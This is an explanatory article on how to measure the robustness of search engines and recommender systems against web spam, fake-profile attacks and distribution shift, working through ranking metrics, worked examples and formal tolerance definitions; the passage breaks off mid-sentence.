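# Measuring the robustness of search engines and recommender systems under attack and distribution shift

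## How search and recommendation results are produced and scored

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. A recommender system uses data about a user, usually past ratings or clicks, to suggest films, products or other items the user may like. Both reduce a very large collection to a short list. A system is robust if its performance stays within a stated limit when its inputs, training data or environment change in a stated way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, tie robustness to the first K results (the top-K), because traffic and click-through rates drop sharply further down the list.

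Some of these changes come from manipulated content. In spamdexing, or web spam, someone stuffs a web page with words or links so that it ranks higher than it deserves. Other changes come from manipulated user data. In a fake-profile attack, or shilling, an attacker adds invented users whose ratings or clicks push an item up or down in a recommender's results. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives, and it can happen without an attacker.

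To measure the harm from an attack or distribution shift, an evaluator needs to score the system's output without the change, called the clean performance, and again with it. The difference between the two scores is the performance loss. Both scores depend on how the system builds its list of results, who decided what counts as a good result, and which formula is used.

### The search pipeline

Almost all large search systems work in two stages, according to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025). A first-stage retriever searches the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and picks out several hundred or a few thousand candidates. It has to be fast, so it compares the query with documents using little computation. BM25, the classic method, scores a document by the query words it contains, gives rare words more weight and corrects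 for length. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers) and finds documents whose vectors are close to the query's. The second stage, the reranker, is typically a neural network that takes the query and one candidate together as input. It scores the match more precisely but is far too slow to run on the whole collection.

Evaluators score first-stage retrieval and reranking differently. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) describes a search system for biology papers that merges a BM25 list with a dense list and then reranks the result. Its designers tuned the first stage to find as many relevant papers as possible at large depths, and scored the reranker on how high it ranked the first relevant paper. The goals differ because, as *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains, the reranker usually receives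 between 50 and 1,000 documents and cannot recover a relevant one that the retriever missed.

Attackers face the same limit, because the reranker can only raise a spam page that the retriever has returned. *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) describes two tasks from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluation campaigns. Participants could either search the full collection or rerank a fixed list of 100 documents per query. The fixed list makes rerankers easy to compare, but a robustness test that gives a manipulated document directly to the reranker doesn't check whether the retriever would have returned it.

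### Relevance labels and test collections

Results are scored against a test collection. *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* lists its parts: a set of documents, a set of queries or topics, and relevance assessments, which are judgments of how well a document answers a query. The approach dates from the 1960s and spread through TREC, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has funded since 1992.

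Nobody can read every document for every query, so organisers use pooling, in which they collect the top results of many systems and have assessors judge only those. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail for a collection of short passages. The organisers pooled the top ten passages from each of 82 runs, a run being one system's output for all queries. NIST assessors judged the first 100 passages in each query's pool, and dropped the query if at least half of those were relevant or none was. For the remaining queries, a learning algorithm used the judgments so far to rank the rest of the collection, the assessors judged the next 25 passages, and the cycle repeated. Of the 500 queries participants had run, 76 ended up in the test set. The organisers filtered queries this way because, a year earlier, there had been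 so many relevant results that the judging budget ran out before the assessors had found a reasonably complete set.

The assessors used four labels:

- 3, perfectly relevant: the whole passage is about what the user asked, and the exact answer is in it
- 2, highly relevant: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material
- 1, related: it seems to be on the subject but does not answer the query
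- 0, irrelevant

Most labels are 0, even in pools made up of the results that systems ranked highest. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) reports that labels in past pools of this track were 64% 0, 17% 1, 13% 2 and 6% 3.

Some metrics treat each result as either relevant or non-relevant, so someone must choose a cutoff on the graded scale. Craswell and colleagues count passages with label 1 as non-relevant but documents with label 1 as relevant. The choice of cutoff can determine whether an attack changes the score at all.

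Pool depth determines how far down a ranking a score can be trusted. In *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for search across languages, every pooled run contributed at least its top 20 documents, so those runs are guaranteed complete judgments when the metric stops at rank 20. A page that an attacker writes afterwards has no judgment, so the evaluator has to assign a label, usually 0. That is reasonable for pure spam, but less so for a relevant document with a few altered words. Such a document may still answer the query well, and scoring it 0 would then exaggerate the damage.

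Language models can now produce the missing labels cheaply. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites studies in which replacing human labels with automatic ones barely changed the order of the systems, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) of 0.8 or higher. It also cites an argument that such models miss fine distinctions that human assessors make. The second point may matter more for a robustness test, because the result of an attack often depends on the label of one document, whereas the order of systems can stay the same despite many wrong labels.

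Test collection scores are meant for comparing systems and are not absolute, according to NIST slides on common complaints about the method. An average of 0.7 by itself doesn't show much about how satisfied users are. A before-and-after comparison on the same queries and labels is much closer to the method's intended use.

### Metrics that count relevant results

Suppose a search returns five results with the labels 3, 0, 2, 0 and 1, in that order, and the collection holds no other relevant documents. Take every label from 1 upward as relevant. Write $rel_i = 1$ if the result at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if not, and $R$ for the number of relevant documents in the collection, here 3. Precision is the share of the top K that is relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that made it into the top K:

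$$\text{Precision@}K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} rel_i \qquad\qquad \text{Recall@}K = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{K} rel_i$$

The example scores 3/5 = 0.6 on precision@5 and 3/3 = 1 on recall@5. Neither score depends on the order of the five results. Precision@K can be computed without knowing $R$, the number of relevant documents in the collection, but $R$ still affects it. The textbook section *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* (2008) points out that with only eight relevant documents, even a perfect system scores no more than 0.4 on precision@20. The same section calls precision@K the least stable of the common measures. Recall@K can reach 1 when there are few relevant documents, but not when there are more than K.

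The hit ratio is cruder because it gives a list with one relevant result the same score as a list with five. The score is 1 if the top K contains at least one relevant result and 0 otherwise, and its average over queries or users is the share that got something useful.

Reciprocal rank looks only at the first relevant result:

$$RR = \frac{1}{\text{rank of the first relevant result}}$$

The reciprocal rank (RR) of a query is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or 0 if there is none. The example has a relevant result at rank 1, so $RR = 1$. The mean over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). MRR suits searches where one correct answer is enough, because results below the first relevant one don't affect it.

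Average precision (AP) takes the precision at the rank of each relevant result and divides the sum by $R$:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} rel_i \cdot \text{Precision@}i$$

For the example this is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/5)/3 = 0.756. Relevant documents that the system never retrieves add zero, so AP depends on both order and completeness, though it treats labels 1 and 3 alike. MAP is the mean of AP over queries. According to the textbook section, MAP has especially good discrimination and stability, but a single system's score commonly ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 across queries. Scores vary less between systems on the same query than between queries for the same system, so a small set of test queries can give a badly unrepresentative average.

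### NDCG

None of those formulas separates an excellent result from a marginal one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, proposed a family of metrics to do so, from two observations: highly relevant documents are worth more than marginal ones, and any document is worth less the further down it stands, because fewer users will get to it. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the labels and divides each by a number that grows slowly with rank. In the form that *RankSHAP* (2024) uses, with $l_i$ for the label at rank $i$:

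$$\text{DCG@}K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{l_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The divisor is 1 at rank 1, 1.585 at rank 2, 2 at rank 3 and 2.585 at rank 5. So the example has

$$\text{DCG@}5 = \frac{3}{1} + \frac{2}{2} + \frac{1}{2.585} = 4.387$$

A perfect ordering would put the labels 3, 2 and 1 first, and has the ideal DCG

$$\text{IDCG@}5 = \frac{3}{1} + \frac{2}{1.585} + \frac{1}{2} = 4.762$$

Normalised DCG, or NDCG, is the ranking's DCG divided by the ideal DCG, so here NDCG@5 = 4.387/4.762 = 0.921. Dividing puts all queries on the same scale from 0 to 1, however many good documents they have, but the score no longer reflects how good the available documents were. If the best page in the collection has label 1, a system that puts it first can still score 1. A harmless off-topic page and a page that installs malware both have label 0, so they affect the score equally.

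### One spam page at rank 1

Now a spam page with label 0 enters at rank 1 and pushes every other result down one place. The top five labels become 0, 3, 0, 2, 0, and the document with label 1 moves to rank 6. DCG@5 falls to 3/1.585 + 2/2.322 = 2.754. The ideal DCG@5 stays at 4.762 because the spam page is not relevant, so NDCG@5 is 2.754/4.762 = 0.578.

| Metric | Before | After | Loss as a share of the clean score |
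|---|---|---|---|
| Hit ratio@5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Precision@5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Recall@5 | 1 | 0.667 | 33% |
| Average precision, whole list | 0.756 | 0.5 | 34% |
| NDCG@5 | 0.921 | 0.578 | 37% |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

The same event produces a reported loss of anywhere from zero to one half, depending on the metric. An evaluator who accepts a loss of up to 35%, for example, would pass this system on recall and fail it on NDCG. If the spam page lands at rank 2 instead, reciprocal rank stays at 1, while NDCG@5 drops to 0.811 and recall@5 still falls to 2/3.

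The cutoff between relevant and non-relevant labels matters just as much. Under the stricter passage rule, only documents labeled 2 or 3 count as relevant. Both are still in the top five after the attack, so recall@5 stays at 1.

NDCG has more hidden settings than the other metrics. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) lists two typical ways to turn a label into a gain: the label itself (linear gain) or $2^{l}-1$ (exponential gain), under which a 3 is worth seven times a 1. The second version appears in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) under the same name, NDCG. Organisers can also assign points as they see fit. In a TREC task on writing reports from news stories in four languages, Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, gave their four labels 3, 1, 0 and 0 points, so that a document which merely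 touches on the topic earns nothing. The discount varies too. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided by the logarithm of the rank, not of the rank plus one, and with base 2 that leaves rank 2 without any discount. The spam example comes out differently under each choice:

| Version of NDCG@5 | Before | After | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear gain, today's usual discount | 0.921 | 0.578 | 37% |
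| Exponential gain | 0.946 | 0.608 | 36% |
| Points 3, 1, 0, 0 for labels 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.964 | 0.640 | 34% |
| Yes-or-no gain, labels 1 to 3 worth 1 | 0.885 | 0.498 | 44% |
| Linear gain, original 2002 discount | 0.833 | 0.710 | 15% |

The last row differs from the others because it gives ranks 1 and 2 equal weight. Moving the best document from rank 1 to rank 2 therefore doesn't reduce its contribution to the score, and most of the damage no longer shows up in the score.

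Järvelin and Kekäläinen build the ideal ordering from all known relevant documents for the query, whether or not the system returned them. Some definitions, read literally, sort only the retrieved results. In the example, the document with label 1 would then drop out of both the ideal ordering and the returned list. This would lower the ideal DCG, so NDCG@5 after the attack would be 0.646 instead of 0.578, hiding part of the attack's effect.

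The value of a metric can depend on the software that calculates it. Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021), in *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, ran ten code libraries on the same recommendations and test set. Precision and recall matched across the libraries, but MAP took five different values, from 0.003 to 0.073, partly because of bugs and partly because the libraries divided by different things: the number of relevant items, the length of the list, or the smaller of the two. One library returned a hit ratio of 1.15, which is impossible for a share of users, because it was calculating the average number of hits. The three also read 15 papers that introduced recommendation models, and in seven of them could not readily tell which metric definition was meant. A clean score and a score under attack should therefore come from the same code, because a loss calculated from two different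 papers' scores may only reflect a difference between two programs.

### What a recommender learns, and how its output is scored

A recommender starts from a table of users and items in which only a few cells contain feedback. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which developers split the known feedback into a training set and a test set. They fit a function that returns a value for any user and item, adjusting it to match the training feedback as closely as possible, and then use the test set to measure how well it predicts feedback that was not used in training. Because the system infers taste only from this table, fake users can change its recommendations, and so can ordinary noise, such as an accidental click or a present bought for someone else.

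The form of a recommender's output depends on the data it learns from. With star ratings, the system can predict a number, such as 4.2 stars for a film. Clicks and purchases contain no rating to predict, so the system ranks the items and presents the top of the list, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains. The same data can be used for both tasks. *Ensembles at Any Cost?* (2026) predicted raw ratings in one set of tests, and in another turned every rating of 4 or 5 stars into a positive signal and used those signals to rank items.

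Evaluators score a top-K list with the metrics already defined, treating each user as a query. The labels are the weak point because no assessor judges relevance. An item counts as relevant if the user rated or clicked it in the test set, and everything else usually counts as non-relevant. In MovieLens-1M, a standard film dataset, more than 95% of user–film pairs have no rating. Otero (2026), in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation*, explains that a system therefore gets no credit for suggesting a film the user would have loved but never rated, and that systems that favor popular items look better than they are. Attack studies have the same problem, because the score does not change when a promoted item displaces a good but unrated film.

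*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) shows how badly such scores can mislead. It ranks about a hundred model configurations twice on each of two datasets, once using held-out interactions in the usual way and once using much denser feedback. For films, the denser feedback was the stated interest of 51 users in a pool of recommendations. For short videos from the KuaiRec dataset, it was a table of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos with 99.6% of the cells filled. The two film rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.43 at best, and the film model that ranked first on dense feedback never placed higher than 23rd in the usual test. On the videos, the correlation was negative under every design tested. The paper does not isolate the cause, and the video data are unusual in that they use watch time in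 place of ratings and have no time order. Even so, a small performance loss under attack or distribution shift is little evidence of robustness if the clean score measures the wrong thing.

For predicted ratings the arithmetic is simpler. With $n$ test ratings $r$ and predictions $\hat r$, the mean absolute error and the root mean square error are

$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum |\hat r - r| \qquad\qquad RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum (\hat r - r)^2}$$

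Lower is better for both MAE and RMSE, but RMSE gives more weight to large errors. Four predictions that each miss by one star give an MAE and RMSE of 1. If three are exact and the fourth misses by four stars, MAE is still 1 but RMSE is 2. An attack that badly distorts predictions for a few items therefore raises RMSE more than MAE, while one that shifts every prediction slightly raises both about equally.

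Neither error metric depends on the order of the items, which is what the user sees. Suppose a user would give two films 5 and 4 stars. Predictions of 4.4 and 4.6 are each off by only 0.6 but put the films in the wrong order, while predictions of 3.5 and 2.5 are each off by 1.5 but get the order right. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, found that improvements in RMSE often did not improve the recommended lists, and that a simple method with no personalisation outperformed some common algorithms. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that NDCG and recall are the most common metrics in the papers it surveys, and that error metrics are being used less. Predicted ratings remain useful for studying attacks, partly because prediction shift, the average change in predicted ratings that an attack causes,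 can be computed without knowing any true ratings.

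## Turning robustness into a testable claim

The claim that a search engine is robust is testable only if it specifies what may change and how much loss is acceptable. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, treats robustness as a relation in which one thing must stay stable while another changes within a limited range. The stability needs a tolerance, since few applications require it to be perfect. In search and recommendation, what should stay stable is usually the value of a metric on the top K results, while documents, queries or user data change.

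A claim that someone else can check has six parts. The example below uses a result from *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which added typing errors to search queries. The paper sets no threshold, so the δ of 0.05 is only an illustration.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| System | LambdaMART, a ranker built from decision trees, reordering the 100 documents per query that a word-matching method has fetched |
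| Metric | MRR on 5,193 queries from MS MARCO, a collection of web documents |
| K | 100 |
| Permitted change | Adding, removing, replacing or swapping letters inside a randomly chosen word of the query |
| Budget | One such edit per query |
| Threshold (δ) | A loss of at most 0.05 |

LambdaMART scored 0.271 on the original queries and 0.235 on the edited ones, a loss of 0.036, so the claim holds. With two edits per query, the score dropped to 0.210, a loss of 0.061, and the claim fails.

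The permitted change needs the most care, because authors use the word "robustness" for quite different changes. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean stable recommendations when part of the data is damaged, and their survey excludes papers that deal only with bias or sparse data. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) covers attacks as well as problems without an attacker, and *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) includes sparse and imbalanced data. A recommender that withstands fake users may still do badly for a new user with three ratings, so two papers could correctly reach opposite conclusions about its robustness.

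### A limit on how far the top-K score may move

For search, Liu and colleagues provide a formal definition. Write $R_M(f; D, K)$ for the average of metric $M$ on the top K over all queries in a test set $D$, when model $f$ does the ranking. With $D_{test}$ for the original test set and $D^*_{test}$ for the changed one, the model is δ-robust for that metric if

$$\left|R_M(f; D_{test}, K) - R_M(f; D^*_{test}, K)\right| \le \delta$$

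The model stays fixed, and only the test set changes. Liu and colleagues adapted the formula from differential privacy, which requires that one person's data barely affect a published result. They leave the value of δ to be chosen for each application.

In the adversarial form of the definition, the changed test set is the original one plus a set of manipulated documents. Experiments generally limit these to 10% of the original number of documents. In a collection of 3.2 million documents, that allows 320,000 manipulated ones, when ten are enough to fill one query's top 10. This limit also doesn't restrict how much a manipulated document may differ from an ordinary one. A more useful limit states how many documents attackers may add or edit for each query, and how many words they may add or edit in each.

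Because $R_M$ is an average, an attack on a few queries hardly affects it. With 5,193 test queries, a metric that runs from 0 to 1, and a δ of 0.05, an attacker could push 259 queries from a perfect score to zero and the system would still pass. A test for attacks on particular queries should average over those queries alone.

For distribution shift, the changed test set comes from a new source, such as a patent library instead of a web crawl, or contains new kinds of query. Liu and colleagues count misspelled queries as a shift, whereas Wu and colleagues class them as an attack. The formula is the same either way, but a claim of robustness to random typing errors is much weaker than a claim of robustness to errors that someone has chosen to do damage.

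Liu and colleagues also define a per-query form that needs no changed test set. It limits the variance of the metric across ordinary queries to δ. This δ is in squared units, so a threshold for average loss can't be reused directly.

### A limit for every change within the budget

Zhang and colleagues define robustness for recommenders differently. Their formula contains two versions of the letter epsilon, one for the budget and one for the acceptable deviation. With $B$ for the budget and δ for the deviation, it becomes

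$$\left|f_{T}(D_{test}) - f_{T+\Delta}(D_{test})\right| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \|\Delta\| \le B$$

Here $f_T$ is the recommender trained on the clean data $T$, and $f_{T+\Delta}$ is the one trained after a change $\Delta$ to that data. The size of the change, $\|\Delta\|$, could be the number of fake users or of altered clicks. The formula doesn't specify the measure, so the evaluator has to state it.

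In this definition, the training data change and the test data stay the same. Zhang and colleagues chose it because many recommenders can't make recommendations involving a new user or item until their developers update the model. Fake users therefore do harm through the training data. A search engine, by contrast, can return a new page as soon as it is indexed, without a model update. Attackers can also tamper with a search engine's training data, but Liu and colleagues found little work on this.

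An evaluator can test a search engine by adding manipulated documents and running the same model again. Testing a recommender requires adding fake users to the training data, training a second model and scoring both models on the same test data. Training usually involves chance, so the two models can differ even without an attack, and a fair comparison means training each one several times. In a news recommendation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the SASRec model had an NDCG@20 of 6.50 ± 0.33 percent on clean data and 6.34 ± 0.50 percent after a fake-profile attack. The drop of 0.16 percentage points is smaller than either spread, so the attack may not have affected accuracy.

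The bound for recommenders is a much stronger claim than Liu and colleagues' inequality because it must hold for every set of fake users within the budget, including sets nobody has thought of. The inequality compares two particular test sets, so an evaluator can check it by calculating two averages.

The two formulas also subtract different things. In the search definition, both terms are metric scores. Read literally, $f_T(D_{test})$ is the recommender's output, such as its predicted ratings, not a score for that output. The two definitions can therefore disagree about whether a system is robust. If an attack replaces every film in a list with an equally good one, the output changes completely while NDCG stays the same. If it raises every predicted rating by half a star, the predictions change but the order of the films does not, so NDCG again stays the same. Ranked lists also can't be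 subtracted directly, so the evaluator first has to choose a measure of how different two lists are. In practice, many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues survey use metrics instead and report the relative change $|M'-M|/M$, where $M$ is the clean score and $M'$ the score after the change.

### What an attack test can establish

One counterexample refutes the claim that no change within the budget lowers performance by more than δ. Finding harmless changes does not prove the claim unless the evaluator has tested every change within the budget.

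It is sometimes possible to check every change an attacker could make. For a query of six five-letter words, there are about 1,100 ways to add, remove, replace or swap letters inside one word, and a computer can go through them quickly. But a single fake user who gives one to five stars to 20 of the 3,900 films in the MovieLens-1M dataset can have more than $10^{67}$ different profiles, which is too many to check.

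Random sampling supports a narrower claim. Wu and colleagues drew one random edit per query, so their scores estimate the average harm from random typos. If an evaluator draws 1,000 random changes and none pushes the loss above the threshold, they can reasonably conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of such changes would. But an attacker doesn't draw at random and will look for the rare changes that do. If a system passes an attack test, the evaluator can say that the loss stayed within δ for the attacks tried, at the budget tried. For some models, a mathematical proof can certify a result for every permitted change.

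A claim about every change can also be too strong for any useful system to meet. Suppose any page in the top 10 must stay there after any one-word edit. A good page in the top 10 can be turned into a page about something else by replacing its words one at a time. Each version differs from the previous one by a single word, so every version must stay in the top 10, including the off-topic page at the end. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves a general version of this. If small changes to an input may never remove a behavior, and small steps connect all inputs, then the model shows the behavior either always or never. Hornischer sees more promise in a probabilistic notion of robustness. A limit on the average score also avoids the problem, because some pages may drop out of the top 10 as long as the average stays within the limit.

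Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, every change within the budget counts, whatever the attacker knows. In a test, that knowledge matters a lot because it affects which changes the evaluator will find. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can calculate which edits will move a document most. A black-box attacker has no such access but can send queries and study the results. Liu and colleagues describe the usual black-box method, in which the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the real one, attacks the substitute and relies on the attack also working on the real one. They consider this effective against search engines because every query returns a whole ranked list to learn from, so keeping the model secret is weak protection.

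A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a system that has withstood only black-box attacks has passed the easier test. It may have passed because the attacker's substitute model was a poor imitation of the system. The owner of a system has its parameters and can run white-box tests even if real attackers never could. For a black-box test, the claim should state how many queries the attacker may send and what the system returns. For example, Wu and colleagues take some of their data from a ranking competition in which the attackers were students who did not know the ranking function. From the second of eight rounds on, the students saw the previous round's ranking and everyone's documents.

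### When the worse system passes

The formulas for search and for recommenders both use an absolute value, so they treat a gain like a loss. Gains do happen. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested four dense retrievers on altered queries. When synonyms replaced words in the queries, a model called GTE-Qwen2 reached 105% of its original score, while ReasonIR, a model specialized in reasoning, fell from 24.1 to 18.7, or 78%. A two-sided limit of 4% would fail both. For an evaluator who cares about harm, the better condition is one-sided:

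$$\text{clean performance} - \text{changed performance} \le \delta$$

A gain still deserves a look, because the changed test set may simply be easier.

Papers also differ in how they write the same result. ReasonIR's retention of 0.78 would be a "drop rate" of −22.4% in Wu and colleagues' notation and a relative change of 22.4% in Zhang and colleagues' notation. Higher is better for retention and the drop rate (−5% is better than −22%), while lower is better for the relative change, which would also be 22.4% if the score had risen by that much.

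A more serious problem is that the condition, even when one-sided, can fail a better system and pass a worse one. Suppose that under attack system A falls from 0.70 to 0.60 and system B from 0.40 to 0.36. With δ = 0.05, A fails and B passes, even though A scores higher under attack than B does without one. Relative loss also favors B, at 10% compared with 14% for A.

This also happens in published data. The table shows some of Wu and colleagues' results for one typo per query. BERT is a language model from Google that reads the query and document together. DSSM and DRMM are older neural rankers.

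| System | Clean MRR@100 | With one typo | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSM | 0.1220 | 0.1210 | 0.0010 | 0.8% |
| LambdaMART | 0.2710 | 0.2353 | 0.0357 | 13.2% |
| BM25 | 0.2612 | 0.2004 | 0.0608 | 23.3% |
| BERT | 0.2798 | 0.2026 | 0.0772 | 27.6% |
| DRMM | 0.1335 | 0.0875 | 0.0460 | 34.5% |

DSSM's score barely drops when queries contain typos, and Wu and colleagues call it the most robust model against them, but they note that it performs poorly on the original queries. BERT still scores two-thirds higher than DSSM on queries with typos, so DSSM's stability isn't a reason to use it. DSSM may be stable because it breaks words into short groups of letters, so one wrong letter leaves most of the groups intact. That technique may be worth building into a better ranker.

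BM25 and DRMM show how absolute and relative loss can disagree. DRMM passes and BM25 fails with an absolute threshold of 0.05, but the results reverse with a relative threshold of 30%. This happens because DRMM starts with a lower score, so the same absolute loss is a larger share of it. Absolute loss measures how much worse the results have become on the metric's own scale, while relative loss measures the share of the system's original performance that is gone, so neither is the one correct measure. Anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose which system passes.

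Absolute thresholds also work poorly when scores are low, as they often are for recommenders. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with random misclicks, a standard recommender based on matrix factorization had a clean NDCG@20 of 0.0457. It could not have failed a test with δ = 0.05, because even a drop to zero would have been smaller than the threshold. A relative threshold fixes this problem, but a search engine that returned the same list for every query would still pass both kinds of typo test with zero loss.

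Defenses can look good for the same reason. In that misclick test, the matrix factorization model fell from 4.57% to 3.55%, a relative loss of 22%. R1, a regularization method meant to reduce the effect of noise, cut that loss to 18%. But the model with R1 scored worse on both clean data (4.01%) and noisy data (3.29%), and its relative loss was smaller only because it started from a lower score.

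### Reporting the levels as well as the loss

The older statistical idea of robustness did not have this problem. According to Zhang and colleagues, the term originally covered three properties. Efficiency meant that a method works well when its assumptions hold, stability meant that small deviations have little effect, and non-breakdown meant that large deviations don't make it collapse. For example, if someone types 50 instead of 5 in the ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the mean jumps from 4.4 to 13.4 while the median stays at 4. A method that answered 4 whatever the ratings were would be just as stable as the median, but it would not be efficient. A limit on performance loss requires stability but not efficiency, so it would not rule this method out.

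Wu and colleagues began closer to the older idea. They divided the robustness of rankers into three parts: how much performance varies across ordinary queries, how well a model handles new kinds of query or new document collections, and how well it withstands changes that someone makes to queries or documents. Their formulas define robustness to shifts and attacks as the average score on the new or attacked data, without subtracting anything. By that definition, BERT is more robust to typos than DSSM. In their experiments, however, they mostly measured robustness to shifts and typos by the drop rate, which ranked DSSM as more robust.

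The drop rate depends on which score counts as clean. Wu and colleagues trained ColBERT, another ranker based on BERT, on questions about places and tested it on questions with numerical answers, where it scored 0.227. They report a drop of 30%. Judging by the figures, they compared this score with 0.325, the score of a ColBERT trained on numerical questions. Their written formula instead uses the same model's score on questions about places, 0.432, which gives a drop of 47%. Both comparisons are reasonable. The 30% is what the operator loses by not having the right training data. The 47% is how much worse the model does on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, though part of that gap may only mean that numerical questions are harder.

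The score under attack isn't enough either. With one typo per query, BERT and BM25 score almost the same, at 0.203 and 0.200. But BERT has lost more from its score without typos, and with two typos it falls to 0.138, below BM25's 0.145. A large loss can be a sign that a slightly larger attack budget will do much more damage, but it isn't a reliable one, since DRMM loses 34.5% with one typo and only 38% with two.

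So a report should give the clean score, the changed score and the loss together. With both levels, readers can also work out which system suits their own conditions. ColBERT scores 0.336 on clean queries and 0.164 with two typos, and LambdaMART scores 0.271 and 0.210. If a share $p$ of queries contains two typos and the rest none, the expected scores are

$$0.336 - 0.172p \quad \text{for ColBERT} \qquad\qquad 0.271 - 0.061p \quad \text{for LambdaMART}$$

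ColBERT and LambdaMART have the same average score when the share of queries containing two typos is $p \approx 0.59$. Below that share, ColBERT gives better results on average, even though it loses 51% of its score to such typos and LambdaMART loses only 23%. This calculation is less useful against a deliberate attack, because the attacker decides how often to strike.

### How to justify δ

None of these definitions specifies a value for the tolerance δ. Freiesleben and Grote argue that the right tolerance depends on the use, and that a model that supports clinical decisions needs a much stricter one than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They are surely right, but their argument doesn't determine a specific value for either use.

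One way to set δ, the largest acceptable loss, is to compare the ranker with what the operator would use instead. BM25 takes little compute, so a neural ranker that scores below BM25 under the same typos is no longer worth running. δ is therefore the ranker's score without typos minus BM25's score with them. For BERT with one typo, δ is 0.2798 − 0.2004 = 0.0794, and BERT just passes with a loss of 0.0772. With two typos, δ is 0.1345, and BERT fails with a loss of 0.1422. The evaluator can fix this rule before the test, although the value of δ is known only afterwards. The rule also keeps a useless system from passing just because it is stable. If a ranker's score without typos is already below BM25's score with them, δ is negative and the ranker fails even if it loses nothing.

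Another way is to choose a metric that translates into something users would notice. If the hit ratio for the top 10 falls by 0.01, a net one in every hundred searches no longer has a useful result in the first ten. An operator with a million searches a day can decide whether 10,000 more failed searches are acceptable, but would find it much harder to decide whether a loss of 0.01 in NDCG is acceptable.

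Measurement error limits how small δ can be. In the SASRec experiment, the scores varied by 0.33 to 0.50 percentage points, so those runs could hardly settle a claim with a δ of 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues mark the drops that differ significantly from zero, and they do not mark the fall of another neural ranker, Duet, from 0.1392 to 0.1315. This does not establish that Duet is robust, because a small or noisy test can miss a real loss. A robustness claim requires the whole confidence interval for the loss to lie below δ, so the evaluator needs enough queries to make the interval narrow.

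However δ is chosen, it should be fixed before the test, along with the choice between absolute and relative loss. Evaluators who can't defend a single δ can test several budgets and publish the score at each. Readers can then apply their own threshold and see at what budget the system stops meeting it. Zhang and colleagues mention studies that report results this way, showing how performance changes as noise or attack strength increases.

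## Measuring how much a ranked list changes

A recommender's average score can stay exactly the same while its lists change a lot. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two users who each see three recommendations. User u would like items 1 to 8, and user v would like items 5 to 12. The developers then retrain the model on changed training data.

| User | List before | List after | Liked items before | Liked items after |
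|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 1 | 2 |
| v | 1, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 | 2 | 1 |

The two lists contain three liked items in total both before and after. Zhang and colleagues calculate the hit ratio as the share of all liked items that appear in the lists, so it stays at 3/16 and the loss is zero. The simpler hit ratio, which gives each user a 1 or a 0, doesn't change either, because both users still have at least one liked item in their lists. Even NDCG@3, averaged over the two users, stays at 0.5, because both times the lists have between them one liked item at each of ranks 1, 2 and 3.

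In this example, scores for each user would show that u's list got better and v's got worse. But even those scores don't change when one result replaces another with the same label. To detect such replacements, an evaluator has to compare the lists themselves and measure list stability, which is how similar the lists are before and after a change, regardless of their quality. This comparison needs no relevance labels, so an operator can run it on every query in a log, not just the few dozen that assessors have judged.

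### The first result

The simplest measure is top change, which Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, applied to the ranking competition between students. With $L_1$ for the first result before the change and $L'_1$ for the first result after it:

$$TC = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L'_1 \neq L_1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

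The average of top change over all queries is the share of queries with a new first result. In the example, top change is 1 for user u and 0 for user v. It suits products that use only one result, such as a voice assistant that reads out a single answer. Its weakness is that a swap between two almost equally good pages counts as much as a spam page moving to the top.

Top output, which Zhang and colleagues credit to Shriver and colleagues, is more lenient. It is the share of users whose new first item was already somewhere in their old top K:

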